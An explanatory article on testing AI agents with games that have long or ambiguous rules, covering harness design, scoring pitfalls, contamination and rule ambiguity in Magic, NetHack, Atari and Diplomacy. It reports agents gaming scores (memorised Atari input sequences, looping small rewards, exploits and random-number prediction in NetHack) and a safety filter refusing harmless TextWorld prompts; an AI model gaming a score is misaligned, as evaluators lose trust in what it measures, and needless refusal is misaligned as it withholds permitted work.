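# Testing AI agents on games with complicated rules: rule ambiguity, edge cases and what the scores mean

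## How a game is turned into a test of AI

A game benchmark has an AI model play a game under fixed conditions and turns the result into a score. Computer scientists have tested programs on chess and checkers since the 1950s. For large language models, which take in and produce text, researchers have added games that people learn from long written rules. These include *Magic: The Gathering*, a trading card game in which players duel with decks built from thousands of different cards; *Civilization*, a computer strategy game about running an empire; *NetHack*, a dungeon adventure from 1987; and *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness, played mostly with cards. These games test whether a model can read instructions, apply them and plan far ahead. But their rules are sometimes ambiguous or don't cover a situation, which rarely happens in chess, and a bad score is then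 hard to interpret.

### The parts of a game benchmark

*LLM CHESS* (2025) describes a benchmark with about as few parts as possible. The model can fetch the current board, fetch a list of legal moves, or make a move, which ends its turn. A chess program enforces the rules and records each new position. The opponent is either a player that picks legal moves at random or, for the more promising models, a chess engine with adjustable skill. Games with longer rules need the same parts, but each part is more complex.

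The rulebook is the written rules as people read them, including any glossary, corrections and official answers. MTG Wiki's *Comprehensive Rules* lists Magic's main rules document at 292 pages in June 2024. This excludes the text on the cards, which overrides the general rules wherever the two conflict. Wizards of the Coast, the game's publisher, updates the rules and the official wording of some cards with each new set, partly to fix errors, as Magic Judges' *An Unofficial Innistrad Remastered Update Bulletin* (2025) explains.

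A rules engine is the program that holds the state of the game, lists or checks legal actions and works out their results. XMage, an open-source engine for Magic, covers more than 28,000 different cards. Programmers build an engine by turning the English of the rulebook into code, so the engine contains their reading of the rules, as far as they got. Another Magic engine, mage-go (2026), is a fresh implementation that handles only two players and leaves out the mechanics of later sets. Nothing guarantees that two such programs agree on every card they share. (A few tests do without an engine: in MTG Bench the model has to keep to the rules by itself.)

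The agent is the AI model that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. The harness is the software around it that supplies its prompt, tools and memory and sets how many retries it gets. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. Small choices in the harness can change a score. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which pits language models against specially trained players of a card game, the harness replaces any unreadable or illegal reply with a random legal move and never lets the model try again. Sending back an error message and allowing a second attempt would make it a different test of the same model.

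*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a fuller harness. The prompt contains a compressed rulebook and a guide to the tools. The agent can look up cards, view the map, find routes in text form and keep a directory of notes. It can also open the full rulebook, the glossary and a guide to how the digital version differs from the printed game. This last guide matters because the program's rules apply wherever they conflict with the printed ones, and an agent that has studied only the printed rules will get those cases wrong.

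Tests differ in what the AI plays against. In mage-bench, language models play Magic on XMage and can face other language models, XMage's own computer player, or a crude automatic player called Potato. Epoch uses Earthborne Rangers as a single-player game with no opponent. The player has to deal with the terrain, the wildlife and limited time.

The last step is to score the agent, which may mean counting its wins or the goals it completes, as with the 21 objectives available in Epoch's version of Earthborne Rangers. For two-player Magic, mage-bench's *Scoring* page describes Elo ratings, which rise with each win and rise more when the beaten opponent had a high rating. After each game, a separate language model also reviews every decision where the player had a real choice.

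An edge case is a rare situation in which rules interact in a way their ordinary use does not settle. A ruling is a decision on what the rules require in a given situation. Publishers expect to need rulings. In the introduction to the 2013 edition of its *Magic* rules, Wizards of the Coast acknowledges that some card interactions will call for a precise answer however detailed the rules become, and it directs players to customer service. It also issues release notes for each new set, which, according to Magic Judges, include rulings on that set's cards. Players who disagree at a table stop and ask someone, but a rules engine produces some result for every situation its code can reach, including ones nobody considered when writing it. Its result can therefore amount to a ruling that no person ever made.

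### One turn of Magic, step by step

In mage-bench, the XMage server runs the game, and a small client program connects to it as an ordinary player would. According to mage-bench, the harness repeatedly waits until the game needs a decision, sends the state to the model, and passes the model's choice back. The model gets the same information that a human player would have. The benchmark's developer, who writes as GregorStocks, published the full prompt in *I taught LLMs to play Magic*, a discussion thread from February 2026, so readers can follow a turn closely.

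Suppose the agent holds Lightning Bolt, a spell that deals 3 damage to any target. Casting it takes one red mana, a resource that players get from land cards. The opponent has an unused land, Forest, and a creature, Grizzly Bears, that 2 damage would kill. The opponent also has one card in hand that the agent cannot see.

The agent calls a tool named pass_priority. Priority is the right to act next, and the tool returns when the agent next has priority and a decision to make. The reply lists the card Lightning Bolt under a short label, say p3, with the number of lands still available. The engine interprets the rules on timing and cost and lists only the cards that the player may legally cast at that moment, so the agent never has to interpret those rules itself.

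The agent has to know what the card does. It can rely on its training or call another tool to fetch the official wording. Mage-bench supplies no rulebook, and GregorStocks counts on the models having learned the rules from the internet. So the agent interprets both the card's text and a general rule that the card does not mention: a spell takes effect only after the opponent has had a chance to respond, and the most recent spell takes effect first.

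The prompt can also be read in two ways. It tells the model to play its playable cards before passing, and then to pass only when there is nothing more it wants to play. A model that takes the first part literally casts Lightning Bolt now, while one that gives weight to the word "want" may hold the spell for a better moment, as experienced players often do. GregorStocks aimed to give no strategy advice, but this instruction comes close to it.

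If the agent casts the spell, it calls choose_action with the label p3 and names the Bears when the game requests a target. The harness translates both replies into moves that the engine accepts. The engine then checks that the target is legal, takes the mana and lets the opponent respond. The opponent casts its unseen card, Giant Growth, on the Bears, which adds 3 to their power and toughness until the end of the turn. Under the rule on order, Giant Growth takes effect first. The Bears can then survive 4 damage, so they live when Lightning Bolt deals 3. The engine has applied the rules on order, damage and survival, and the next call to pass_priority returns the new state.

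Magic's rules settle every step of that exchange, but the agent used a card and gained nothing, and the record of moves does not show why. It may have taken a sensible gamble against a card it could not see, or it may have misread the rules and assumed that the damage would arrive at once. If it misread the rules, it would make the same mistake again next turn.

### Four properties that "complex" can mean

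Players call both Go and Magic complex, but for different reasons. Go has very few rules but a huge number of possible positions. Players take turns placing stones, remove opposing groups they have surrounded, may not immediately undo a capture by recreating the previous position, and at the end compare the areas they control. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which gives at most 3^361 arrangements, a number with 173 digits. An agent that loses at Go has almost certainly been outplayed, because the rules leave little for it to misread.

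Magic also has a vast number of positions, but it stands out for its number of rules, because nearly every card adds one. The cards in XMage alone form about 392 million pairs. No rules writer has examined each pair, so the general rules have to cover them all in advance. A long rulebook is not necessarily ambiguous, though. Many of Magic's pages settle cases that a shorter text would have left open.

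Hidden information is a separate issue, and even a tiny game can have it. In Kuhn poker, two players each get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, so only six deals are possible. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) prints a prompt from its version of the game, in which the model holds the jack, its opponent has checked, the pot contains two chips, and the model may check or bet. The rules are clear, so the only difficulty is that the model cannot see its opponent's card.

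Rule ambiguity is a situation in which the written rules allow two or more results, or give none. It can occur even in a simple game. If a one-page card game's only rule for tricks is that the higher card wins, the result is undefined when both players lay a seven. Rule ambiguity is different from hidden information, though people confuse them because both leave a player uncertain. In Kuhn poker, the opponent's card is hidden, but it is stored in the engine and a good player can estimate the odds. The two sevens have no correct result until somebody makes a ruling, so the agent can only guess which result the programmer chose, or play the card and find out.

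### Why evaluators want complicated rules

Mage-bench's *About the Project* argues that chat benchmarks reward flattery and that coding benchmarks have become easy to game, with scores close to the maximum, whereas a competitive game gets harder as the opponents improve. This is a good argument for competitive games, but it applies equally to chess or Go, which have simpler rules. The case for Magic is that it has features chess lacks, including hidden hands, spells that interrupt one another, and plans that have to survive both over many turns.

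The main example comes from Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), a July report whose headline no longer holds for newer models. The game is Earthborne Rangers. Epoch wanted a game that models would not have memorised, that needed little vision, and that mixed broad strategy with turn-by-turn tactics. One playthrough, meaning one complete attempt at the part of the game under test, takes an experienced person two to four hours. The player first builds a deck, choosing from four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which give 32 broad types before any individual cards are picked. The player then has to work out how the rules interact. For example, harm, which the game calls fatigue, removes cards from the top of the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The deck is therefore the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards. A player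 who understands each of those rules but misses the connection will pursue objectives and run out of time.

Epoch treats learning such a game as a stand-in for learning an unfamiliar job, which also requires a newcomer to read, connect and apply instructions. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because a new employee can usually ask a colleague what an unclear instruction means.

Test designers also choose between old rules and new ones. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) uses hexfolk, a strategy game written from scratch in November 2026 so that no model could have been trained on its rules. But a new game's rules are largely untested. Players have spent more than thirty years finding holes in Magic's rules, and the publisher has patched many of them, whereas the designer of a game that is a few weeks old has to find the holes before the agents do.

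### What a lost game can mean

An agent can lose a game because of poor strategy, a misread rule, a confusing interface or an engine error, and the final score does not show which. It may have a card's cost or effect wrong, which GregorStocks acknowledged still happened in mage-bench in February 2026, more often with cheaper models. The interface can also cause mistakes. When mage-bench asks about the opening hand in Magic, "true" means throwing the hand away and "false" means keeping it, so a model that mixes them up can lose a good hand it meant to keep. Game engines can have errors too. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, called EBR-bench "extremely well constructed" but found a bug in its engine, which Epoch AI fixed on August 27, 2026.

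Designers can narrow down the reasons a model might fail. Epoch chose a text-based game partly so that weak vision would not be the main cause of failure. *lmgame-Bench* has separate harness modules for perception, memory and reasoning, which researchers can switch on or off to see what each contributes. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) introduced TavernBench, which uses the online card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds and has some tasks on carrying out the rules and others on choosing a good play. Anthropic recommends that tasks be clear enough for two experts to agree independently on whether an attempt passed. It also says that if a strong model fails a task every time, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable.

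The most common safeguard is to offer the agent only legal moves. This prevents illegal play, but it also removes the most visible sign that an agent has misunderstood a rule. An agent that is wrong about what a card does will still pick a legal move, and its mistake will look like bad strategy.

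## What went wrong with earlier game benchmarks

Researchers encountered unreliable game scores well before they had language models to test. From 2013 onwards, they tested other kinds of AI on Atari video games, the online games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*, and NetHack, and several impressive results turned out to depend on something besides skill. Designers have since fixed some of these faults, but others have reappeared in tests of language models.

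### Memorised moves in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment lets an agent play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Marc Bellemare and three colleagues introduced it in 2013. Researchers used it mainly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by the points it earns. They wanted methods that would do well on many games without information specific to any one game.

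*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness. Each game began in the same state, and the same joystick inputs nearly always led to the same result. An agent could therefore find one good sequence of inputs and replay it without using the screen. Its play would look expert, but the sequence would stop working if something small in the game changed.

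Some of the same researchers had built an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this. It stores every sequence of actions and observations it has been through as a branching tree. Because the game never varies, the Brute needs to try a branch only once to learn exactly how many points it yields. It then follows the best path found so far, occasionally trying a random action in case that leads to a higher score. In an early comparison, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

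The remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed is called sticky actions. At every step, the environment ignores the agent's new action with a fixed probability, written ς, and repeats the previous action instead:

- with probability 1 − ς, the environment carries out the new action;
- with probability ς, it carries out the previous action again.

They set ς to 0.25, so a new action takes effect at once 75% of the time, one step late about 19% of the time, and two steps late about 5% of the time. An agent can correct for a short delay if it watches the screen, but not if it is replaying a memorised sequence. If the sequence contains 20 changes of input, the chance that all 20 happen on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

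Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that the AI company DeepMind had trained to play from screen images. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over its last 100 games.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
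| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute had about twice DQN's score in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapsed in every game, while DQN's changed by at most 11%. Sticky actions also hurt a simpler learning method in the same experiment, even though it didn't exploit the lack of randomness. That method used hand-designed features of the screen, and its scores fell by 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders.

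Other researchers had tried milder remedies. Some had the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start. This varies the starting position but leaves everything afterwards as predictable as before, so methods like the Brute still do well. Others replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one random hop can throw the character off the edge. Under sticky actions, the agent can see the danger and stop pressing the button, and the earlier input probably won't persist long enough to kill the character.

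Sticky actions soon became common practice. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, turns them on by default. In its experiments, they usually lowered scores but did not change the ranking of the two agents tested. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used the same repeat probability, 0.25, throughout.

Newer benchmarks mostly avoid this problem by using games that change every time. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on six game environments that generate new levels, so an agent is unlikely to see the same level twice. Shuffling the decks has a similar effect in Magic. Fixing the shuffle so that every model gets the same cards makes the comparison fairer, but it brings back some of the problem if agents can replay the game.

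### Averages that one game dominates

Atari games count points on very different scales, so an average of raw scores means nothing. Researchers convert each one to a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The random score comes from a player that presses buttons at random. The human score, or human baseline, is the measured performance of people on the same test. An agent that matches the random score gets 0, and one that matches the human score gets 1, or 100%. In the DQN results that Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015, the human baseline came from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours.

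Five of their 49 games show what can happen next.

| Game | Random | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 122% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 26% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |

The mean of the five scores is 564%, but without Video Pinball it is 70%. The median, or middle value, of the five is 122%. In Video Pinball, DQN scored 26,427 points more than the random player, while the human tester scored only 1,041 more. Dividing the first number by the second gives a score of about 2,539%, which mostly reflects how little the tester gained over random play. The 564% mean therefore doesn't show that DQN was more than five times as good as a person.

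These five games are an extreme selection, but the same thing happens on the full set. Wang and colleagues calculated in 2016 that DQN's mean score over 57 games was 228% and its median 79%. DQN was far better than the human tester by the mean, but somewhat worse by the median.

The conditions of the test also matter. In the experiment by Machado and colleagues, DQN scored 673 in Space Invaders without sticky actions. On DeepMind's scale this is 35%, against the 122% in the table. DeepMind had trained for four times as many frames and then reported the best version of the agent that appeared along the way. Machado and colleagues object to this practice because the best of several noisy results is, on average, too flattering. (The Brute's 148 points with sticky actions come out at exactly 0%.)

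Many later papers reported the median, which one extreme score cannot distort. But an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without affecting its median. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. The earlier MuZero had a higher mean and median but scored below the human tester on several games. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recommended dropping the top and bottom quarters of all results and averaging the rest. The 2019 Atari paper compared agents with human world records instead of the human tester, and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might be wrong.

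Paglieri and colleagues score every game in BALROG from 0 to 100, so no single game can dominate the average. But a failure unrelated to skill can still lower a model's average. Gemini models got zero on TextWorld, a set of text adventures with tasks such as cooking a potato, because Google's safety filter flagged the prompts as unsafe. With six games in the benchmark, a zero on one can lower a model's average by up to 17 points. Anyone who saw only the average would have underestimated how well Gemini 1.5 Pro plays.

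### Simplified rules and unequal interfaces

In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a team of five AI agents, beat the reigning *Dota 2* world champions, OG, 2–0. In *Dota 2*, two teams of five players fight each other, and each player controls a hero with its own abilities. Each hero therefore adds rules to the game, much as a card does in *Magic*. The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes at the time, and OpenAI also left out items that let one player control several units at once.

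Cutting the pool from 117 heroes to 17 reduced the number of possible matchups between two teams of five from about 22 quadrillion to about 4.9 million. The match therefore left out most of the combinations in which abilities interact unexpectedly. OpenAI had trained agents on pools of up to 25 heroes, but they did not learn fast enough to reach professional level in time. So the restriction concealed a limit of the system, which could master a given set of rules but needed more training for each addition.

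OpenAI was open about the restrictions, and OG had agreed to them. OpenAI's system won a remarkable victory at a large part of Dota 2. The problem was headlines that didn't mention the restrictions. Magic tests can have the same fault, because a high rating on mage-go would cover only the part of the game that its programmers have written.

OpenAI Five also played through a different interface from its human opponents, who watched a screen and moved a mouse. Its agents received about 16,000 numbers describing everything their team could see, including enemies' health, which a person has to estimate by looking.

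People argued more fiercely about the interface of AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the real-time war game *StarCraft II*. In matches that DeepMind made public in January 2019, AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Human players see one part of the map at a time and move a camera to see the rest, but this version of AlphaStar could see all the visible parts at once. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and Komincz beat it in a live match.

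Critics also objected to AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional it played. Critics replied that the average was irrelevant, because AlphaStar had bursts of well over 1,000 actions a minute in the battles that decided games. Every action in those bursts was precise, whereas many of a professional's clicks are repeats that change nothing. AlphaStar could pull each wounded unit out of a fight at the last moment, on several fronts, so it could win with a mediocre plan. The critics had the stronger argument, because a benchmark doesn't measure strategy if an agent can pass it through speed.

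DeepMind largely accepted the point. The version of AlphaStar it described in *Nature* in October 2019 had a camera-like view of the map and could take at most 22 actions, including camera movements, in any five seconds. Wünsch approved the limits. AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server, which is better evidence than the earlier ten wins.

Language models are often at a disadvantage to human players. They take seconds or minutes to choose a move, so most designers pick games that wait for the player. They can also do worse when given the view a person would have. When Paglieri and colleagues added a picture of the game to the text description in 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 played worse than with the text alone, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well with it. A ranking of those four models would have depended partly on whether the designer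 included the picture.

### Contamination and saturation in chess and Go

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates models. For specialised programs, matches against people became saturated in chess soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, the turning point was 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Today's leading chess and Go programs would win practically every game against any person, so programmers compare them by having them play each other instead.

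A saturated score can also hide a weakness. KataGo, a free Go program, was far stronger than any human when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find its faults. By 2023 that opponent was winning more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mainly by leading it to misjudge large groups of stones arranged in a ring. An amateur player learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Ordinary opponents had almost never created those positions, so KataGo's rating did not reflect the weakness.

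Large language models started from a much lower level, so chess became a useful test again. The random opponent in LLM CHESS exposes models that cannot finish a won game but is a poor measure of models that can. The benchmark's designers can delay saturation by raising the level of the adjustable engine as models improve.

A benchmark is contaminated when the test, or advice on solving it, is in the model's training data. This hardly matters for a program like AlphaGo, whose makers trained it on Go and claimed only that it played Go well. With a language model, evaluators usually want to draw a broader conclusion about reasoning or planning. Chess is a poor basis for that conclusion because the internet holds billions of recorded games and centuries of analysis of the opening moves. A model can play the first ten moves of a popular opening perfectly by recalling them, then blunder as soon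 as the position is new. If it plays well for longer, the evaluator has to work out how much of its play comes from memory rather than calculation.

Designers can make recall less useful by changing the starting position. Chess960, which Bobby Fischer announced in 1996, shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 arrangements, making most memorised openings useless. General chess knowledge, such as how a bishop moves and why a fork is strong, still helps the model, and only an invented game such as hexfolk removes that advantage too.

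Whether contamination is a fault depends on what the test is for. Mage-bench supplies no rulebook, so it relies on what models learned about Magic in training. This is reasonable for a test of skill at Magic, since human experts have also read a great deal about the game. But the same contamination would ruin a test of whether a model can learn rules from a document.

New games can also saturate quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose mechanics the player has to discover without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores for that model at six levels of reasoning effort. One set ranges from 17.5% to 62.7%, so the test still distinguishes between effort levels. The other scores are all between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the model did about as well with no extra reasoning as with the maximum.

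### NetHack, where points are not progress

In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon whose layout changes with every new game. According to *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026), to win the player has to reach the bottom, seize the Amulet of Yendor, carry it back to the top, cross a series of further worlds and offer it on the right altar. Players call this ascending. Death is permanent, and the next attempt starts from nothing. A win takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps, and people who avoid outside guides need years to master the game.

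NetHack also keeps score, awarding points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper into the dungeon, among other things, so an agent can build up a decent total by fighting weak monsters near the entrance. Machado and colleagues had warned of this problem in Atari games, where some agents maximised their score by repeating a loop of small rewards and ignoring what a person would consider the aim of the game.

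In 2020 Küttler and colleagues released the NetHack Learning Environment, which made the game fast and convenient enough for reinforcement learning. A competition followed at the NeurIPS AI conference in 2021. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro et al., 2022) reports that it ran for 144 days and drew 631 submissions. No agent came close to winning the game, so the ranking depended on median points.

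Hand-written bots, which follow rules coded by people for decisions such as when to fight, flee or eat, took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, has a list of strategies in order of priority and picks among them as the situation changes, according to *LuckyMera* (2023), a paper on another framework for NetHack agents. The best hand-written bot had nearly three times the median score of the best entry in the neural-network category, RAPH, which itself relied heavily on hand-written parts. The trained networks had almost five times the median score of the 2020 baseline, but that baseline was very low.

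*NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) put the gap at more than four times. The two figures may differ because the papers treat hybrids like RAPH differently. Piterbarg and colleagues recorded AutoAscend's games, along with its strategy at each moment, and trained networks to imitate it. Their best network beat earlier purely neural agents by 127% when it learned only from recordings, and by 25% when it also practised by playing the game. It still trailed AutoAscend, and they concluded that scaling up alone would not close the gap.

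All of these comparisons used points, so they showed which agents were better at collecting points. Points are related to winning, since a character who dies at once collects very few. But nobody knew how much closer an agent with twice the points had come to an ascension.

In March 2024, *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues) presented NetPlay, the first language-model agent to play NetHack without any training on the game. BALROG followed in November and replaced the points with a measure of progress. According to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page, its designers recorded the dungeon levels and experience levels that players reached in a large set of human games, and whether each player won. From these they estimated the chance that a person who reaches a given level goes on to win. The start of the game counts as 0% and a win as 100%.

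An agent's score is the highest value it reaches on either scale. Suppose 2% of the people who reached dungeon level 10 eventually won, and 4% of those who reached experience level 9 did. An agent that reached both levels would score 4%, even if it died immediately afterwards.

This is clearly better than using points, because killing weak monsters forever no longer raises the score. But people who get to dungeon level 10 have usually prepared for it, so their chance of winning reflects their equipment and skill as well as their depth. An agent that rushes down the stairs with a weak character gets the same credit even though it is about to die. The percentage is therefore a good guide to an agent's chance of winning only if the agent plays roughly as people do.

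In 2024 the best model on NetHack, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.5%. Paglieri and colleagues found that lack of knowledge was not the main reason for the low scores. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described it as very dangerous when they asked. Decades of NetHack advice are available online, and the models had evidently absorbed much of it, but this contamination did not make them competent players.

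### The first win by a language model

On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, the first recorded win by a language-model agent. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) documents the game. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie in version 3.6.7, through a text terminal on the public server Hardfought, and took 37,140 game turns to win. Other bots had won earlier. BotHack won mostly through an exploit (a way of scoring that the program allows but the designer did not mean to measure) that later versions of the game have removed, and another bot won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers.

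Kenny, a developer who has never ascended, had been working on this for some time. A post of January 30, 2026 on the blog *Vaguely Aligned* described a hand-built harness and a series of models that struggled with the game. Kenny believed then that winning required designing the perfect interface by hand. In September, Astra wrote its own harness. Kenny wrote none of the code and did not read it.

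The harness presented the terminal screen with some added structure. Astra could send several actions at a time, with safeguards against continuing blindly when something changed, and small helper programs did tedious work. Astra kept its notes in files, so it did not depend on one very long conversation. In BALROG, o1-preview chose one action at a time and saw only the last 16 observations, so it had little chance of remembering where it had left a useful item thousands of steps earlier.

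The rise from 1.5% progress to a win in under two years is therefore due partly to a different model and partly to a different test. A person who writes the harness deserves some of the credit for a good result, but Astra built its own, which was arguably the harder part of the task. Kenny chose the other conditions, and two of them affect what the win means.

The attempt was open-book, and the material available to Astra included NetHack's source code. This is normal among players, and Ryan and colleagues call reading the source "practically a rite of passage" for enthusiasts. But it matters a great deal in a test of how agents handle unclear rules. NetHack's guidebook leaves most of the mechanics for players to discover, while the source code is the rules engine itself and contains an exact answer to every question about what the game will do. An agent that can look up those answers never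 has to decide between two readings of a rule, whereas a Magic player with only the rulebook and the cards has no such reference.

The win also came on the third attempt, and the first had come fairly close. Three games are too few to estimate a success rate, since an agent that wins one game in ten would still have a 27% chance of winning at least once in three tries. Ryan and colleagues, whose company has its own search program for NetHack, describe the wins by bots and AI agents so far as narrow escapes that involved lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. The Valkyrie is widely considered the easiest character to win with. Astra has shown that a language model can finish NetHack, but showing that it can do so reliably would take many more games, with other characters and with the number of attempts fixed in advance.

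## What makes a rule ambiguous

Unlike NetHack's source code, a rulebook written for people can leave questions open in several ways that need different fixes. The 1959 board game *Diplomacy* has examples of most of them, because its players have spent decades collecting situations that the rules don't settle.

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect together. Every unit has a strength of 1, so a lone unit cannot dislodge another, meaning force it out of its place. A neighbouring unit can support an attack, which adds 1 to the attack's strength. An enemy cuts that support by attacking the supporting unit, even if the enemy's attack fails. A fleet at sea can convoy an army from one coast to another, but the convoy fails if an enemy dislodges the fleet. An adjudicator, either a person or a program,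 works out the result.

### Silence, conflict and vague wording

A rulebook can be ambiguous because no rule covers a situation. Suppose that in Diplomacy, Italy orders an army from Tunis to Naples, fleets in two seas both offer to carry it, and an enemy dislodges one of them. According to a history of the rulebooks on The Alexandrian, a games blog, the original rules left unclear whether the army would still move. Under the 1971 edition, the army stayed in place if any of its routes failed, but this let a hostile player sabotage a convoy by adding a fleet to it and arranging for someone to dislodge that fleet. Under the 1982 edition, the army stays in place only if every route fails.

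Two rules conflict when each is clear, they require different results, and nothing establishes which has priority. Berch gives an example from Diplomacy's pre-1982 rules in *The Ultimate Tactical Ploy and Diplomatic Challange*. France orders an army from Clyde to Edinburgh, an empty neighboring province. England, without being asked, orders a fleet to convoy that army, and Russia dislodges the fleet. Under the movement rule, the army moves to Edinburgh because nothing opposes it, but under the convoy rule it stays in Clyde because its convoy failed. England has a reason to want the second result, because its dislodged fleet could then retreat to Edinburgh.

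Rod Walker, who wrote a guide to the game, thought the convoy was irrelevant and the army obviously moved. Berch wanted the convoy rule to prevail, partly because players cannot refuse unwanted support either. Allan Calhamer, the game's designer, thought the case needed another rule.

People often try to settle such conflicts with a general principle. In The Diplomatic Pouch's *About the Convoy Paradox Resolution*, a collection of readers' letters, Rod Spade argues that specific rules should override general ones and later rules should override earlier ones. Simon Szykman, whose proposal prompted the letters, replies that the rulebook explicitly marks exceptions in other places, so a new player has no reason to assume an unmarked one. Many of these arguments don't arise in Magic because its rules explicitly give a card's text priority over the general rules.

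A vague term has a clear meaning in ordinary cases but not in unusual ones. For cases like Berch's, the 1982 edition of Diplomacy had the adjudicator choose between land and sea according to the player's "intent as shown by the totality of the orders". Although The Alexandrian dismisses this rule as worthless, it works in Berch's example, where France ordered no fleet to help and evidently meant the army to go by land. But if a French fleet had also offered a convoy, perhaps as a backup, two careful adjudicators could have disagreed about what France intended.

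Differences between editions can make a rule ambiguous even when each edition is clear. Hasbro's 1999 rulebook replaced the test of intent with a rule that an army went by sea if its player owned one of the convoying fleets or wrote "via convoy", and otherwise went by land. Players could not enter those words in that year's computer version, so under its manual the army arrived if either route worked. Suppose France orders an army from Clyde to Edinburgh and offers its own fleet as the convoy, but Russia dislodges the fleet. The army stays in Clyde under the printed rules but reaches Edinburgh in the computer game. An agent that knows only that it is playing Diplomacy cannot tell which result to expect.

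Experts also change how they read a rule. Lucas Kruijswijk maintains a widely used set of test cases for Diplomacy programs, which he revised after a new rulebook appeared in 2023. He reports in *After 15 years, version 3.0 of the DATC!* that he had changed his mind about convoys to neighbouring provinces. Two of the cases now have different correct answers.

### Unwritten conventions and the order of events

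Players fill some gaps in the rules by habit, without noticing. For example, some Magic cards require a player to choose a number. *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2020) points out that the general rules did not cover how to name one. By convention, players may use any description that both accept, such as 2^100.

Letting players describe a number however they like is harmless until the exact number matters. Churchill and colleagues describe a combination of cards in which both players choose a number and the larger one wins the game at once. A player could then define a number so intricately that no program could be relied on to tell which was larger. Churchill and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring players to give the number in ordinary binary digits. A rules engine also needs a restriction, because it can only accept numbers that it can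 store. An agent that has learned from human players how to choose numbers may not know about that restriction.

Rules are ambiguous when the result depends on the order of events and they don't specify that order. In Magic, when both players' abilities trigger at the same time, the opponent's abilities take effect before those of the player whose turn it is. Without this rule, two players could apply the same pair of abilities correctly and end up with different positions.

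Kruijswijk's *The Math of Adjudication* explains that the Diplomacy rulebook gives the conditions under which each order succeeds but no sequence for checking them. Programmers often add a sequence, which can introduce errors. In one of his positions, armies in Kiel and Berlin attack each other with equal strength while a weaker enemy attacks each of them from another side. Under all the conditions together, the only possible result is that nobody moves. But some programs resolve one of the two battles first, treat it as finished, and then wrongly let an enemy army into the other province. Which province the enemy enters depends on how the program happens to store the orders.

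The rules themselves are not ambiguous in that position, because the conditions fix the result without any sequence. In other positions they do not.

### The convoy paradox

Circular dependence means that the result of one order depends on a second order, whose result depends in turn on the first. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Library of Diplomacy Tactics* shows how this happens with only four units:

- France orders its army in Brest to attack London, and its fleet in the English Channel to convoy the army.
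- England orders its fleet in Wales to attack the English Channel, and its fleet in London to support that attack.

Suppose the convoy succeeds. The army attacks London and cuts the support. England's attack on the Channel then has a strength of 1 against a defending strength of 1, so it fails. The French fleet stays where it is, and the convoy succeeds, as assumed.

Now suppose the convoy fails. The army never reaches London, so the support stands. England attacks with a strength of 2 against 1 and dislodges the French fleet, so the convoy fails, again as assumed.

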